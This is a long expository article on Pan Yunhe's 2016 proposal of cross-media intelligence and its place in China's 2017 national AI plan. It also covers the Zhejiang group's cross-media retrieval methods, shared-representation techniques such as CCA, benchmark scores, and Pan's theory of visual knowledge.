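# Pan Yunhe's concept of cross-media intelligence and its research agenda

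## What Pan Yunhe proposed in 2016, and why

Cross-media intelligence is Pan Yunhe's name for machine perception, learning, inference and creation that combine several kinds of media, such as text, images, sound and video. Pan, a Chinese computer scientist, proposed the idea in 2016 as one of five directions for "AI 2.0", his term for a new stage of artificial intelligence shaped by the internet, sensors and big data. In July 2017 the Chinese government included all five directions in its national plan for AI.

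Pan is a professor at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou and its former president. He was also executive vice president of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. The author's note to his *Research on the Fundamentals and Applications of the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence* describes him as a pioneer of intelligent computer-aided design and computer art in China.

### Media types and the shared space

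A media type, or modality, is a form of information, such as text, image, video or audio. Before a computer can search or sort such items, software usually turns each one into features, a list of numbers that describe it. The list might hold the share of a picture's pixels in each of 64 colour bands, or the energy of a sound clip in each of 20 pitch bands. Software can then easily compare two pictures by subtracting one list from the other, number by number, squaring the differences and adding them up. A small total means that the pictures have similar colours.

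The same subtraction fails between a picture and a sound. Their lists differ in length, and cutting them to the same length would not help, because the numbers measure different things. If the fifth number measures dark green in one list and a low hum in the other, the difference between them has no meaning. *An Overview of Cross-media Retrieval* (Peng, Huang and Zhao, 2017) calls this mismatch the "media gap".

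One way to compare items of different media types is to place them all in a shared space, a set of coordinates in which distances reflect differences in meaning. A function *f* maps pictures into this space, and a function *g* maps sounds. Each takes a list of features specific to its media type and returns a point with the same number of coordinates, so the distance between picture *x* and sound *y*, written ‖*f*(*x*) − *g*(*y*)‖, can be calculated. Researchers fit *f* and *g* to examples of items that belong together. If the fit is good, a photograph of a tiger is close to a recording of a roar and far from a recording of a violin. A user can then search for sound clips with an image. This is an example of cross-media retrieval, in which the query and the results may be of different media types.

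### The argument for AI 2.0

Pan wanted more than retrieval, and he made his case in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (2016), a five-page article in the journal *Engineering*. The article begins with the history of AI, particularly three setbacks. In 1973 James Lighthill reported in Britain that research on robots had been a spectacular disappointment and should stop. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began its fifth-generation computer project to build a machine with 1,000 processing units that could draw inferences in parallel. By 1992 the ministry had spent 850 million dollars without a breakthrough on the key technical problems. From 1984 the builders of Cyc, an encyclopedia of common-sense knowledge for machines, tried to enter that knowledge by hand, until search engines and internet data overtook them.

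Pan concludes that AI failed each time because it did not fit its information environment, meaning the networks, devices and data around it. He adds that research and the information environment both drive the field, but the environment always has the stronger influence.

Cyc fits that conclusion well, because its builders relied on human experts for knowledge that machines could soon gather from the web. The other two cases fit poorly, even as Pan tells them. His comment on the Lighthill report is that AI was still in its infancy, which is a point about the age of the field. His lesson from Japan is that innovation and software should lead and hardware should follow. He describes the pattern with the word "consistently", which is strong when only one of the three cases clearly fits. This does limited damage to his argument, though, because his next premise doesn't depend on the history.

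Pan's premise is that the environment has changed. Phones, wearable devices, connected vehicles and city sensors now constantly feed data into networks. Pan describes this as the addition of a third space, cyberspace, to the physical world and human society, and he counts cross-media computing among the new kinds of computing that arise where the three meet. Demand has also changed, with research problems now coming from cities, hospitals, factories and carmakers rather than from academic curiosity. In his account, researchers' goals are shifting too, from simulating a human mind on a computer to building systems that combine machines, people and networks. Finally, data increasingly come from sensors and in mixed media. Pan expects this to challenge even the Turing test, which judges a machine's intelligence by how it handles symbols.

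Pan writes that human intelligence combines what people take in through vision, language and hearing, and uses the whole for recognition, inference, design, creation and prediction. AI in 2016 mostly handled each of these in a separate system. He therefore calls for AI to move from processing visual, auditory and written data by category to "cross-media cognition, learning, and inference". He calls cross-media intelligence a cornerstone of AI because it "allows machines to recognize their external environment", and he holds that the links in meaning between language, sight and sound will be the key to association, design and knowledge creation.

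The other four directions of AI 2.0 are big-data intelligence, which turns data into usable knowledge; internet crowd intelligence, which organises large numbers of people online; human-machine hybrid-augmented intelligence, which combines human and machine abilities; and autonomous-intelligent systems, such as driverless vehicles and smart factories.

In a single paragraph, Pan calls for research on perception, learning and inference across media types, and on "the creation of cross-media technology platforms". The English wording is unclear on whether creation is a fourth ability of the machine or just the building of platforms, but his earlier remarks on design and the creation of knowledge favour the first reading. He also wants theories and models of how machines can analyse language, vision, graphical interfaces and sound, and methods for them to learn and infer across all of these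 independently. Machines should use semantics as the common ground between media to analyse, infer, draw analogies and make associations. He names no algorithm, test of success or date. The article is a programme for funders and researchers, and he says the field was still at an early stage.

### How far the human comparison goes

Pan reports no experiment in which a machine that uses several types of media outperforms a machine that uses one. His argument rests on a comparison with people, which does not by itself show that machines need cross-media intelligence. People born blind or deaf infer, design and create, so even humans do not need every sense to be intelligent. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which Pan discusses as a model of big-data AI, beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 using only board positions as input.

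Pan himself distrusts this kind of reasoning when he discusses robots. He observes that most machines built to imitate living bodies failed in use, citing the US military's four-legged "mechanical mule", and recommends unmanned vehicles and aircraft instead. If copying an animal's legs was a mistake, copying the way humans combine their senses needs some further reason.

Pan's own account of the information environment can supply a reason for machines to use several media types. When the information for a task is spread across several types, a machine confined to one will miss part of it. A street camera with no microphone does not pick up the siren around the corner, and a photograph of a stranger does not contain the name in the caption. Such tasks would require more than one media type even if humans had only one sense. When the media types mostly repeat each other, a second one may help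 with noise or errors, but the machine can do without it. The argument therefore establishes a requirement for some tasks, but not for intelligence in general.

Pan's argument also leaves open how the media types should be combined. An engineer could use one program to turn speech into text, another to caption pictures, and a third to reason over the text. This would keep the separate systems that Pan wanted to leave behind and join only their outputs. To rule it out, he would have to show that converting speech and images to text loses too much, such as the tone of a voice or the layout of a room, which is plausible, but he does not make that argument.

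### The works Pan cites

Pan credits "Chinese scientists" with the concept of cross-media computing and cites a 2008 Zhejiang University paper on retrieval that he co-authored. The rest of his supporting evidence comes from outside China and varies in strength.

Pan's oddest citation is to a paper in *Nature* that he dates to 2013 and calls "2020 vision". He says that it discussed the term "cross-media" for the integration of text, images, voice and video. His reference list correctly gives the paper as Norvig, Relman and colleagues (2010), *2020 Visions*, which appeared on 7 January 2010. It is a collection of forecasts for the first issue of the decade, in which *Nature* asked leading researchers and policy-makers where their fields would be in ten years. Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, wrote the part on the future of search, as Moseman and Israel noted in a press account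 of the collection. A forecast about search might well describe a mixture of text, speech and pictures, but the word "cross-media" is not in the abstract, and Pan quotes no passage that contains it. The citation is therefore weak evidence that anyone outside China had taken up the term.

Pan also cites a 2014 article by David Lazer and colleagues about Google Flu Trends, a service that estimated the spread of influenza from search queries and got it badly wrong. He concludes that combining multiple sources of information is the necessary cure for "big data hubris". The case supports combining sources, but it is weak evidence for combining media types, because the sources were search counts and official health statistics, both of which are series of numbers. *Pokémon Go*, which he mentions for its overlay of 3D graphics on live video, puts two media types on one screen without the phone having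 to interpret either.

Pan's best example is the work of Li Yao and colleagues on generating written descriptions of video, in which a machine carries meaning from one media type into another. Pan presents this as a series of methods, but his two references are the conference version and the preprint of the same paper. One working system still shows that the idea was feasible in 2015.

### Into the national plan

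Pan restated the programme in January 2017 in *Special issue on artificial intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2017), which introduced a set of papers in a journal he edited. He described an AI that combines learning from data with guidance from human knowledge, and that uses data of different modalities for "cross-media learning and inference". Two of the six reviews in the issue dealt with machine perception and media. Tian and colleagues surveyed visual, auditory and speech perception. *Cross-media analysis and reasoning* (2017), by Peng, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, surveyed its subject under seven headings. Peng was also the lead author of the overview of retrieval.

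The State Council, China's cabinet, completed its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. Near the start, the plan lists "cross-media collaborative processing" among the current focuses of AI development. Its goals for 2020 include "important progress" in Pan's five directions. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives these slightly different English names, such as "cross-medium intelligence" for cross-media intelligence and "swarm intelligence" for crowd intelligence.

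The detailed tasks fall into two groups, basic theory and key technologies. Under basic theory, the State Council asks for research on "cross-media sensing and computing", including "sensing that exceeds human visual abilities", active vision in the real world, hearing in natural acoustic scenes, speech in natural interaction, and engines for sensing and reasoning about a whole city. Most of these items concern one sense at a time and are close to the subjects of the review by Tian and colleagues. Pan had argued for joining media types, which appears mainly under key technologies, as "cross-medium analytical reasoning technology".

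DigiChina's English translation of the State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017) obscures two terms in the list of tasks. It calls the first task "cross-medium unified indicators", but the Chinese is 跨媒体统一表征, "unified cross-media representation". This means a common form for items of different media types, which is the purpose of a shared space. The translation also uses "knowledge map" for 知识图谱, the ordinary Chinese term for a knowledge graph, a store of facts in which entities are nodes and the relations between them are links. With those corrections, the tasks are unified representation; understanding of associations and mining of knowledge; building and learning knowledge graphs; the evolution of knowledge and reasoning with it; intelligent description and generation; and an engine for analysis and reasoning.

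This list nearly matches the first six of the seven headings in Peng and colleagues' survey, in the same order. The journal received the survey on 7 December 2016 and published it the next month, half a year before the plan. Either the plan's drafters worked from the survey or both groups drew on a common outline, most likely the Chinese Academy of Engineering's study of AI 2.0.

Pan proposed and led that study. The author's note to Pan's book also says that he "played a pivotal role in drafting" the national plan and in carrying it out, and that he pressed for AI's inclusion in the state's "Science and Technology Innovation 2030" megaprojects. The note is promotional, but the shared list of five directions supports it well. In *2018 special issue on artificial intelligence 2.0*, Pan (2018) summarised the plan, with cross-media computing among its basic theories, and cited his 2016 article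 on the character of the next generation of AI, but did not claim to have written any of the government's text.

The book is the English-language outcome of the academy's study, and the fourth of its seven chapters is on cross-media intelligence. The bookseller's listing gives no year of publication.

### Intended uses

In 2016 Pan listed three potential applications: intelligent security, innovative design and digital creativity. The last two follow naturally from his earlier career. He did not explain "intelligent security", which could mean anything from a factory alarm to a network of street cameras.

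The State Council added commerce by encouraging businesses to use cross-media analysis and reasoning. It also called for data platforms that combine geographic location, online media and basic data about cities. For public security, it called for policing products that combine several kinds of sensor with video analysis and biometric identification. These products mix media types, although the passage on public security does not use the term "cross-media".

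The applications Peng and colleagues name in their survey are web content monitoring, analysis of public opinion trends, and healthcare. They also discuss state-run monitoring systems in several countries. None of this is in Pan's 2016 list, and he was not an author of the survey. As the journal's editor-in-chief, he introduced it to readers with a two-sentence summary that mentions representation, mining, reasoning and the evolution of knowledge, but not the applications.

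## How Zhejiang University searched across media types

In 2005, Pan began developing a search method with three colleagues at Zhejiang University, Wu Fei, Yang Yi and Zhuang Yueting. They wanted a user to be able to submit a sound clip and get back pictures, or whole web pages, on the same subject. The method gets around the media gap by comparing the documents in which sounds and pictures occur together, and never compares a sound with a picture. They extended it in 2007, and the 2008 paper that Pan cited in 2016 as Chinese work on cross-media computing describes a later version.

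### From documents to coordinates

A multimedia document is a set of items of different media types that carry the same meaning, such as a web page about tigers with a photograph, a recording of a roar and a paragraph of text. Grouping the items is the hard part, and the method relies on the page's creator having already done it.

Software can compare two such documents one media type at a time, photograph with photograph and recording with recording. It then calculates the distance between the documents from the distances between their items in each media type, as Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2017) explain in *A New Evaluation Protocol and Benchmarking Results for Extendable Cross-media Retrieval*. Similarity in one media type can therefore make up for differences in another. Two pages about tigers may have very different photographs, perhaps an orange animal in grass and a white one in snow,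 but recordings of nearly identical roars. The similar roars reduce the distance between the pages, and therefore between their photographs.

Next, the software builds a graph in which each document is a node and links join similar documents. Pan and his colleagues called it a "semi-semantic" graph, presumably because the links are based on measured features such as colour and pitch, which only partly reflect meaning. Small differences in such features are a better guide than large ones, so the usual way to measure the distance between two documents that are far apart is to add up the lengths of the links along the shortest path between them. Isomap, a method from 2000 that the group cited, works this way.

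Multidimensional scaling turns the graph distances into coordinates, much as one could draw a map from a table of distances between towns. For every pair of documents *i* and *j* with distance *d*ᵢⱼ, it places points *z*ᵢ and *z*ⱼ about that far apart. A common version minimises the sum of (‖*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ‖ − *d*ᵢⱼ)² over all pairs. Each item, whatever its media type, then has the position of its document in a shared space.

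In a made-up collection of three documents, A, B and C, each document has one image and one sound clip. The graph distances are AB = 3, AC = 4 and BC = 5. These fit exactly on a flat map with A at (0,0), B at (3,0) and C at (0,4), because the distance from B to C is then √(3² + 4²) = 5. A user who submits the sound clip from B gets B's image first, at distance 0, then A's at 3 and C's at 5.

Larger collections rarely fit on a flat map without distortion. Four documents that are all the same distance from one another need three dimensions, like the corners of a triangular pyramid, so a flat map has to stretch or shrink some of the distances. With thousands of documents, the designer has to choose how many dimensions to keep and how much distortion to accept.

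### Corrections from users

Features reflect meaning poorly, so the group let users correct the map. Long-term feedback refines the graph itself. Suppose users of the invented collection who submit B's clip keep marking C's image as relevant, and the system shortens BC from 5 to 2 in response. Multidimensional scaling then moves C to about (3.5, 1.9). C's image is now closer to the clip than A's is, and all later users get the new order.

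Short-term feedback lets the system handle items from outside the collection. A new photograph belongs to no document and so has no position. In the 2008 version, as Peng and colleagues describe it, the system shows the user the collection items nearest to the new one, and the user marks them as relevant or irrelevant. If the user marks the images from A and B as relevant, the system could, for example, put the photograph halfway between them at (1.5, 0) and search for sound clips from there. The user supplies the link in meaning and has to do so again for each new query.

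### One space for each media type

The 2005 and 2007 versions built a single space, for documents. In *Harmonizing Hierarchical Manifolds for Multimedia Document Semantics Understanding and Cross-Media Retrieval* (2008), Yang, Zhuang and colleagues, including Pan, used manifolds at two levels, for individual items and for documents. A manifold is a curved surface or line inside a space of many dimensions. For instance, photographs of a turning head differ in thousands of pixels, but they all lie along one curve that follows the angle of the head.

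For the items, the group built a separate "Laplacian" space for each media type. The standard technique of that name gives each pair of items a weight *w*ᵢⱼ, which is high when they are alike and zero when they are not neighbours. It then finds coordinates *z*ᵢ that minimise the sum of *w*ᵢⱼ‖*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ‖², with a constraint that stops all the points from collapsing into one. This keeps neighbours together. Pairs with zero weight drop out of the sum, so the technique, unlike multidimensional scaling, doesn't try to reproduce long distances.

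The group built a semantic graph for the documents and spread the items' features along its links. Each document's description becomes a mixture of its own features and its neighbours', and the search takes place in the space these mixtures define. In principle, a page with a photograph of a tiger but no recording could gain some features of the roars on similar pages, so a search by sound could find it.

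It is hard to say how well any of this worked. In the abstracts of the three papers, Pan and his colleagues call their results effective or encouraging, but name no dataset, rival method or score. The field also had no common test. In *Heterogeneous Metric Learning with Joint Graph Regularization for Cross-Media Retrieval* (2013), Zhai, Peng and Xiao still found few public datasets. The notable one they named dated from 2010 and held only images and text, so it could not have been used to test a search by sound.

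### The group's work without Pan

Pan's co-authors tried other methods at the same time. In *Learning Semantic Correlations for Cross-Media Retrieval*, Wu, Zhang and Zhuang (2006) used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a statistical method that projects two sets of features so that the results correlate as strongly as possible. This put individual items in a shared space without a graph of documents. They used polar coordinates to measure distances in that space and found a way to map new items into it, so that these could also serve as queries. They expected a limited set of training examples to miss some links in meaning, so they used feedback from users to add them.

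Wu and colleagues reported a significant improvement over searching images by image features alone and sounds by sound features alone. Pan's 2016 article lacked this kind of evidence, but the abstract gives no figures for the size of the gain.

Two papers from 2008 again used graphs, but with individual items as nodes. *Mining Semantic Correlation of Heterogeneous Multimedia Data for Cross-Media Retrieval* (Zhuang, Yang and Wu, 2008) joined images, sounds and texts in one graph, linking items that had similar features or appeared together. The query starts with a positive score, which spreads along the links, and the search returns the highest-scoring items of the desired media type.

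Zhang, Wu and Zhuang (2008) replaced the spreading score with the shortest path in *Cross Media Correlation Reasoning and Retrieval*. Their graph connects items of the same media type by the similarity of their features, and connects images to sounds by links between web pages. A photograph of a bird might lead to a similar photograph, and from there to a recording of birdsong on a linked page. The total weight of the path measures how closely the photograph and the recording are related.

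This "reasoning", as the title calls it, is much less than the inference Pan later asked for. Suppose a photograph shows an empty kennel with a broken chain, and a recording from the same moment has barking in the distance. A person would conclude that the dog has escaped. A search along the graph could return more pictures of kennels and recordings of dogs with similar meanings, but it could not draw that conclusion.

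### How much was new

Liu and colleagues credit Wu Fei's group with first defining cross-media retrieval and with its earliest model, the multimedia document. Their judgment may not be fully independent, because one of Liu's co-authors, Yi Yang, then in Sydney, may be the Yang Yi of the Zhejiang papers. It also gives the group too much credit, at least for the idea of searching across media types.

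Three years before the 2005 paper, Zhuang had already helped to build such a search, *Octopus*, with two researchers at City University of Hong Kong (Yang Jun, Li and Zhuang, 2002). Users start from "seed" items of any media type and get back items of any other. Octopus keeps its items in a graph with three layers of links. The most trusted layer records the judgements of earlier users, the next records structural ties such as hyperlinks, and the last records similar features. The prototype follows at most two links from the seeds and collects up to 100 candidates. It then gives each candidate a score that rises with the scores of the items linked to it. Octopus also has both kinds of feedback, since a user's judgement changes the current results and is stored for later searches.

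The prototype handled text, images and video, but not sound, because the team had no audio software available. Yang Jun and colleagues gave examples instead of measurements because, they said, there was no benchmark. In one example, a photograph of the actress Meg Ryan led to her biography, then to the film *You've Got Mail*, and then to the page of her co-star Tom Hanks. The search already had the main features that the Zhejiang group later presented as new. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2010) still called cross-media retrieval "a new type of multimedia retrieval".

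Researchers elsewhere had used other parts of the method before 2005. In 2004, Hardoon, Szedmak and Shawe-Taylor at the University of Southampton published work that used a variant of CCA to place web images and their accompanying text in a common space, and searched the images by their content with a text query. Wu, Zhang and Zhuang used CCA for images and sounds two years later.

Also in 2004, J.-Y. Pan (not Pan Yunhe), Yang and colleagues presented MMG, a graph method for finding correlations across the media in a collection, including video, sound and text. MMG needed no tuning and worked on any collection for which software could measure similarity. A later version, MAGIC, appears in *Cross-modal correlation mining using graph algorithms* (2007).

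MAGIC uses "random walks with restarts". An imaginary walker starts at the query and at each step either follows a random link or jumps back to the start. The items where the walker spends the most time are the most relevant. The shares of time **p** satisfy **p** = (1 − *c*)**Ap** + *c***q**, where **A** holds the chance of following each link, **q** marks the query and *c* is the chance of jumping back. Suppose a sound clip is linked to an image on the same page, and that image is linked to a similar one elsewhere. If *c* is one half and the clip is the query, the walker spends 7/12 of the time at the clip, 4/12 at the first image and 1/12 at the second, so the first image ranks above the second.

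The spreading score of Zhuang, Yang and Wu is closely related to MAGIC's random walk. Zhai and colleagues give a standard rule for spreading labels through a graph, **F** ← *α***SF** + (1 − *α*)**Y**, which has the same form as the random walk and differs mainly in how it scales the links. If the Zhejiang group used a rule of this kind, its search did almost the same calculation as MAGIC, with user feedback added. MAGIC's results are easier to judge than the Zhejiang group's. In captioning images, MAGIC improved accuracy by 58 per cent relative to recent machine-learning methods, a gain that would raise a score of 20 per cent to about 32 per cent.

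The work with Pan contributed less that was new than Liu and colleagues suggest. The group's new steps were to make the multimedia document the unit of the index and to give documents and their parts, including sounds, positions in one space derived from a graph. Pan's 2016 claim that Chinese scientists proposed cross-media computing is defensible for the name and for this line of research, with Octopus as an early example, but the underlying techniques were already in use in Britain and elsewhere.

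### Where the method breaks down

All the graph methods depend on knowing in advance which items belong together. Peng and colleagues note that on the real web these relations are often noisy and incomplete. A page about tigers may also have an advertisement for car insurance, and a graph method would treat the two as having the same meaning. The path from Meg Ryan to Tom Hanks in the Octopus demonstration shows a milder form of the problem. The link between them is real, but not every user who submits her photograph wants his biography.

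New items are a harder problem for the method, because an item without companions has no place in the graph until a user helps place it. The 2006 approach avoids this by computing a position from the item's features, but that position can be wrong. Liu and colleagues trained later methods of this type on half the categories in a dataset and tested them on searches of the other half. Performance dropped noticeably in all these tests.

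Building a graph also takes a lot of computation. A collection of 1,000 documents has 499,500 pairs to compare, and a collection of a million has about 500 billion. Software can skip many of these comparisons, but Peng and colleagues still list time and memory use among the approach's main weaknesses. They also count the labour of users who give feedback as a burden.

Liu and colleagues have a different objection. They call the multimedia document "not very flexible" because it handles its items as a whole. If document B in the invented collection also had an image of the zoo's ticket office, that image would have the same coordinates as the tiger image, and a search with the roar would put both at distance 0. The objection applies most clearly to the 2005 and 2007 versions. The separate spaces of 2008 at least record differences between items of the same media type, and the graphs that Pan's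 colleagues built from individual items don't need the multimedia document.

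## The research agenda from shared representation to visual knowledge

In the survey that Pan introduced in January 2017, Peng and colleagues turned his one paragraph of research goals into a technical agenda. They worked at Peking, Tsinghua, Beijing Jiaotong and Xi'an Jiaotong universities and at two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. None was from Pan's university, Zhejiang, and they give his group's work on multimedia documents only a few sentences. Most of the agenda builds on methods developed elsewhere.

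### Shared representation

The most developed part of the agenda is the shared space, and many of the methods for building one descend from CCA, which Harold Hotelling published in 1936. Let *x* be the features of an image and *y* the features of a sound clip that belongs with it. CCA looks for two lists of weights, *u* and *v*. The weighted sums *u*ᵀ*x* and *v*ᵀ*y* reduce each item to a single number, and CCA chooses the weights that make these two numbers rise and fall together as closely as possible across all the training pairs. It maximises

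corr(*u*ᵀ*x*, *v*ᵀ*y*) = *u*ᵀ*C*₁₂*v* / √(*u*ᵀ*C*₁₁*u* · *v*ᵀ*C*₂₂*v*)

where *C*₁₂ holds the covariances between image features and sound features, and *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ hold those within each media type. The division removes the effect of scale, so larger weights alone do not improve the result.

Suppose software describes images by their share of orange and their brightness, and sound clips by their low-pitched energy and their loudness. All four features have a variance of 1, and features of the same media type are uncorrelated. Orange has a covariance of 0.8 with low pitch, brightness has 0.1 with loudness, and the other two pairs have none. If the features of each media type are added with equal weights, the two sums have a correlation of (0.8 + 0.1)/2 = 0.45. Putting all the weight on orange and low pitch gives the maximum, 0.8, so CCA uses those weights first. The next weights must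 give sums that are uncorrelated with the first ones. Here they select brightness and loudness, which have a correlation of 0.1. Each pair of sums supplies one coordinate of the shared space.

Peng and colleagues call Rasiwasia and colleagues' 2010 CCA model the first well-known cross-media model. Researchers in Southampton and Zhejiang had used CCA for the same purpose years earlier. The 2010 model added a step that converts an item's coordinates into probabilities that the item belongs to categories such as warfare or history.

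Benton, Khayrallah and colleagues (2017) point out in *Deep Generalized Canonical Correlation Analysis* that CCA handles only two media types at once and can only take weighted sums. If *x* is −1, 0 and 1 in three training pairs and *y* is 1, 0 and 1, then *y* is the square of *x*, but their correlation is zero and CCA finds no relationship.

Deep CCA, from 2013, removes the restriction to weighted sums by passing each input through its own neural network. It adjusts the networks and the weights together to maximise corr(*u*ᵀ*f*(*x*), *v*ᵀ*g*(*y*)). A network that learned to square *x* would raise the correlation in the example from 0 to 1. Li, Yang and Zhang (2016), in *A Survey of Multi-View Representation Learning*, use speech to explain why a neural network's layers should help. The pixels of a speaker's face are hard to relate to a sound wave, but lip shapes correlate with units of speech,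 and networks can represent both in their middle layers.

Other networks created a shared space in different ways. The correspondence autoencoder of 2014 compresses an image and a text into two short codes and rebuilds each item from its code. Training reduces the rebuilding errors and the distance between the two codes. Without the rebuilding step, the networks could give every item the same code. All the distances would then be zero, and search would be useless.

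Frome and colleagues also trained their model on images paired with wrong labels. The model incurs a penalty whenever a wrong label's similarity to the image comes within a margin *m* of the right label's. If the margin is 0.2 and the similarities are 0.7 for the right label and 0.6 for the wrong one, the penalty is 0.2 − 0.7 + 0.6 = 0.1.

Deeper networks did not always give better results. Benton and colleagues extended deep CCA to any number of inputs and tested it on recognising speech sounds from a speaker who was not in the training data. Plain acoustic features gave 49 per cent accuracy, ordinary deep CCA 46 per cent and the extended version 54 per cent. During training, the extended version also received the names of the speech sounds as a third input, which may explain part of its lead.

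### Retrieval scores in 2017

In their survey, Peng and colleagues judged the accuracy of shared representations "far from acceptable". The accuracy figures are in Peng's other 2017 review, an overview of retrieval written with Huang and Zhao. They compared 13 methods on XMedia, a dataset they had built from sites such as Flickr and YouTube. It has 12,000 items in 20 categories, including dog, tiger, wind and explosion, with 250 texts, 250 images, 50 audio clips, 25 videos and 25 3D models in each category. They trained the methods on four-fifths of the items and tested them on the rest.

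The measure was mean average precision. A result counts as correct if it belongs to the same category as the query. For each query, the evaluator goes down the list of results and, at every correct item, notes what share of the results so far are correct. If the only two correct items are in first and fourth place, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and their average is 0.75. The score is the mean of these averages over all queries, and a perfect system gets 1.

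| Query and results | CCA | Deep CCA | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image to text | 0.119 | 0.150 | 0.270 |
| Text to image | 0.114 | 0.195 | 0.275 |
| Image to audio | 0.103 | 0.087 | 0.265 |
| Audio to image | 0.078 | 0.065 | 0.274 |

Because one item in 20 was correct, a random order would score about 0.06 or 0.07 in these searches. CCA was therefore only slightly better than chance at finding images from a sound, the kind of search that Pan's group had attempted in 2005. Deep CCA did better than CCA in searches between images and text, where its networks worked on the original items. It did worse in searches with sound, where it received the same ready-made audio features as the other methods.

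The best method in all four searches came from Peng's own group. It cuts items into pieces and connects the pieces of all five media types in one graph. It also trains on the category labels, which CCA ignores. Since the test scores results by category, the labels probably account for some of the method's lead. Even so, a score of 0.27 is roughly what a system would get if one in four results were correct throughout the list.

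Better image features helped the best method nearly as much as better ways of joining media types. On 2,866 image-text pairs from Wikipedia, the best method scored 0.360 with hand-designed image features and CCA scored 0.254. When Peng and colleagues used image features from AlexNet, a neural network for recognising objects in photographs, the best method's score rose to 0.459, although CCA's fell to 0.193. The gain of 0.099 is nearly as large as the original gap between the two methods. The AlexNet features came from research on images alone, and Pan wanted AI to move beyond processing each media type separately.

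### Knowledge graphs and reasoning

A shared space can show that a photograph and a sentence concern the same subject, but it states no facts about that subject. Peng and colleagues therefore wanted knowledge graphs whose entities and relations come from pictures and video as well as text. By their count, existing graphs held trillions of facts, but these came mainly from text, and nobody had designed a graph for cross-media data. One early attempt to add pictures was NEIL, a program that continuously learned visual concepts and their relations from image searches.

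Their main example of reasoning across media types is visual question answering, in which software receives an image and a question about it and replies in ordinary language. Suppose a photograph shows a kitchen with a single chair and a cat asleep on it, and the question is whether a visitor could sit down. The software has to find the chair and the cat in the photograph and work out that the cat is on the seat. It also has to know what chairs are for, and that knowledge has to come from outside the photograph.

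Peng and colleagues thought little had been achieved here. Systems still struggled to use the meaning spread across different media types, and could not reason in complex ways over large collections. The field also had no settled method for acquiring, representing or drawing inferences from cross-media knowledge.

This judgement is plausible, but the survey offers little evidence for it. It gives no accuracy figures for visual question answering and does not define when an answer counts as reasoning. The definition matters because a program can answer "yellow" to a question about the colour of a banana without using the picture. Several of the survey's other examples of reasoning, such as AlphaGo and Google Flu Trends, involve only one kind of data. The scene graph, which lists the objects in an image with their attributes and relations, is closer to the survey's aim. For the kitchen, it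 would contain "cat on chair", which a program could combine with facts from a knowledge graph.

### Description and generation

Image captioning had advanced further. Early programs recognised objects and put their names into sentence templates, which produced stiff prose. Others reused the captions of similar pictures, which read well but could not describe anything new. The newest systems joined an image network to a language network that wrote the caption. They needed many captioned examples and often missed individual objects, so a caption might mention a kitchen but not the cat in it.

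Peng and colleagues found that researchers rarely attempted other directions, such as generating images from text or video from sound. In their overview of retrieval, they do describe work by Reed and colleagues that generated images from written descriptions using a generative adversarial network. In this method, one network produces images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones, and training them against each other improves both.

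The rest of the technical agenda is less distinct. Correlation mining, which finds statistical links between items such as two photographs taken at the same place, overlaps heavily with the work on shared spaces. The "intelligent engine" would combine all the other parts in one system that learns and develops by itself, but the agenda does not include a design for it.

### Learning from data and from people

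Zhejiang's contribution to the same journal issue was *Challenges and opportunities: from big data to knowledge in AI 2.0* (2017), by Zhuang, Wu, Chen and Pan. According to Pan's editorial, they concluded that AI could become explainable, robust and general by combining machine learning with human knowledge, including common assumptions and intuitions.

The two sources of knowledge have opposite weaknesses. A network can learn what chairs look like from photographs, without a written definition, but it may need thousands of examples and cannot readily explain its answers. A written rule that a chair needs support from below is clear and can be used immediately, but people cannot write down everything a machine needs to know, as the builders of Cyc found.

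How to combine them was still an open question that autumn. In *Panel*, an outline for a conference discussion in October 2017, Zhuang, Jain and colleagues asked whether a unified framework for language and multimedia existed, whether any computational method could use common knowledge to improve understanding across media types, and whether deep networks could reason beyond classification.

### Visual knowledge

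Pan proposed a form for some of this explicit knowledge in "On visual knowledge" (2019). Visual knowledge represents the shape, structure, motion and relations of things in a form that a program can inspect and manipulate. The idea comes from psychology, particularly from experiments in which people rotated, folded and scanned mental images. Pan had argued in 1991 that people derive many statements from such images that they could not derive from words alone. For example, most people would picture a kitchen chair and table together if asked whether the back of the chair is higher than the table.

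The basic unit of visual knowledge is the visual concept, which has a prototype (a typical example) and a scope (the range of variation that still belongs to the concept). Suppose a program classifies seats only by height, and its prototype chair is 45 cm high and its prototype bar stool 75 cm. A new seat of 62 cm is closer to the stool, at 13 cm away compared with 17 cm for the chair. But if chairs typically vary by 10 cm and stools by only 5 cm, the new seat is 1.7 typical variations from the chair and 2.6 from the stool, so "chair" is the better answer.

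A concept should also include what the object allows people to do. *Visual Knowledge in the Big Model Era* (Wang, Yang and Pan, 2024) gives the example of a chair, which can support a human. According to the paper's summary of the 2019 theory, a machine should be able to transform, combine and compare concepts, predict what will happen to them, and narrate events. It might turn a chair around, add arms, compare it with a stool, predict that it will tip over and animate the fall. Pan also wanted visual propositions and visual narratives, roughly the pictorial counterparts of statements and stories.

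### One chair in three forms

*Multiple Knowledge Representation of Artificial Intelligence*, a two-page article by Pan (2020), divided the work among knowledge graphs, visual knowledge and deep neural networks. Using a cat as his example, Pan compared knowledge graphs to memory for meanings, visual knowledge to memory for scenes, and deep networks to short-term perceptual memory.

A knowledge graph records that a chair is a kind of seat, that it has legs and that a stool is another kind of seat. It is suited to looking up facts and reasoning with symbols. Visual knowledge represents the chair as a three-dimensional model with a seat, a back and four legs, each with its size, position and possible movements. A deep network trained on photographs with and without chairs estimates whether a new photograph contains one.

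Only the model makes it easy to tell whether an armchair will fit under a desk. If the arms are 65 cm high and the space under the desk is 62 cm high, it will not. An ordinary knowledge graph does not contain the chair's shape, and a network trained only to recognise chairs does not give measurements.

Pan wanted the three forms to support one another. Software can reconstruct the model of a chair from photographs taken from several sides, then match it to the entry for "chair" in the graph. The graph lists the stool as a related seat, so the software removes the back from the model and adjusts the height. It can then render images of the new model from many angles and use them to train the network to recognise stools, even with few photographs of real ones. Pan described the same process for the cat. Software could modify its model to represent tigers and leopards because all three belong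 to one family.

### What an engineer could build

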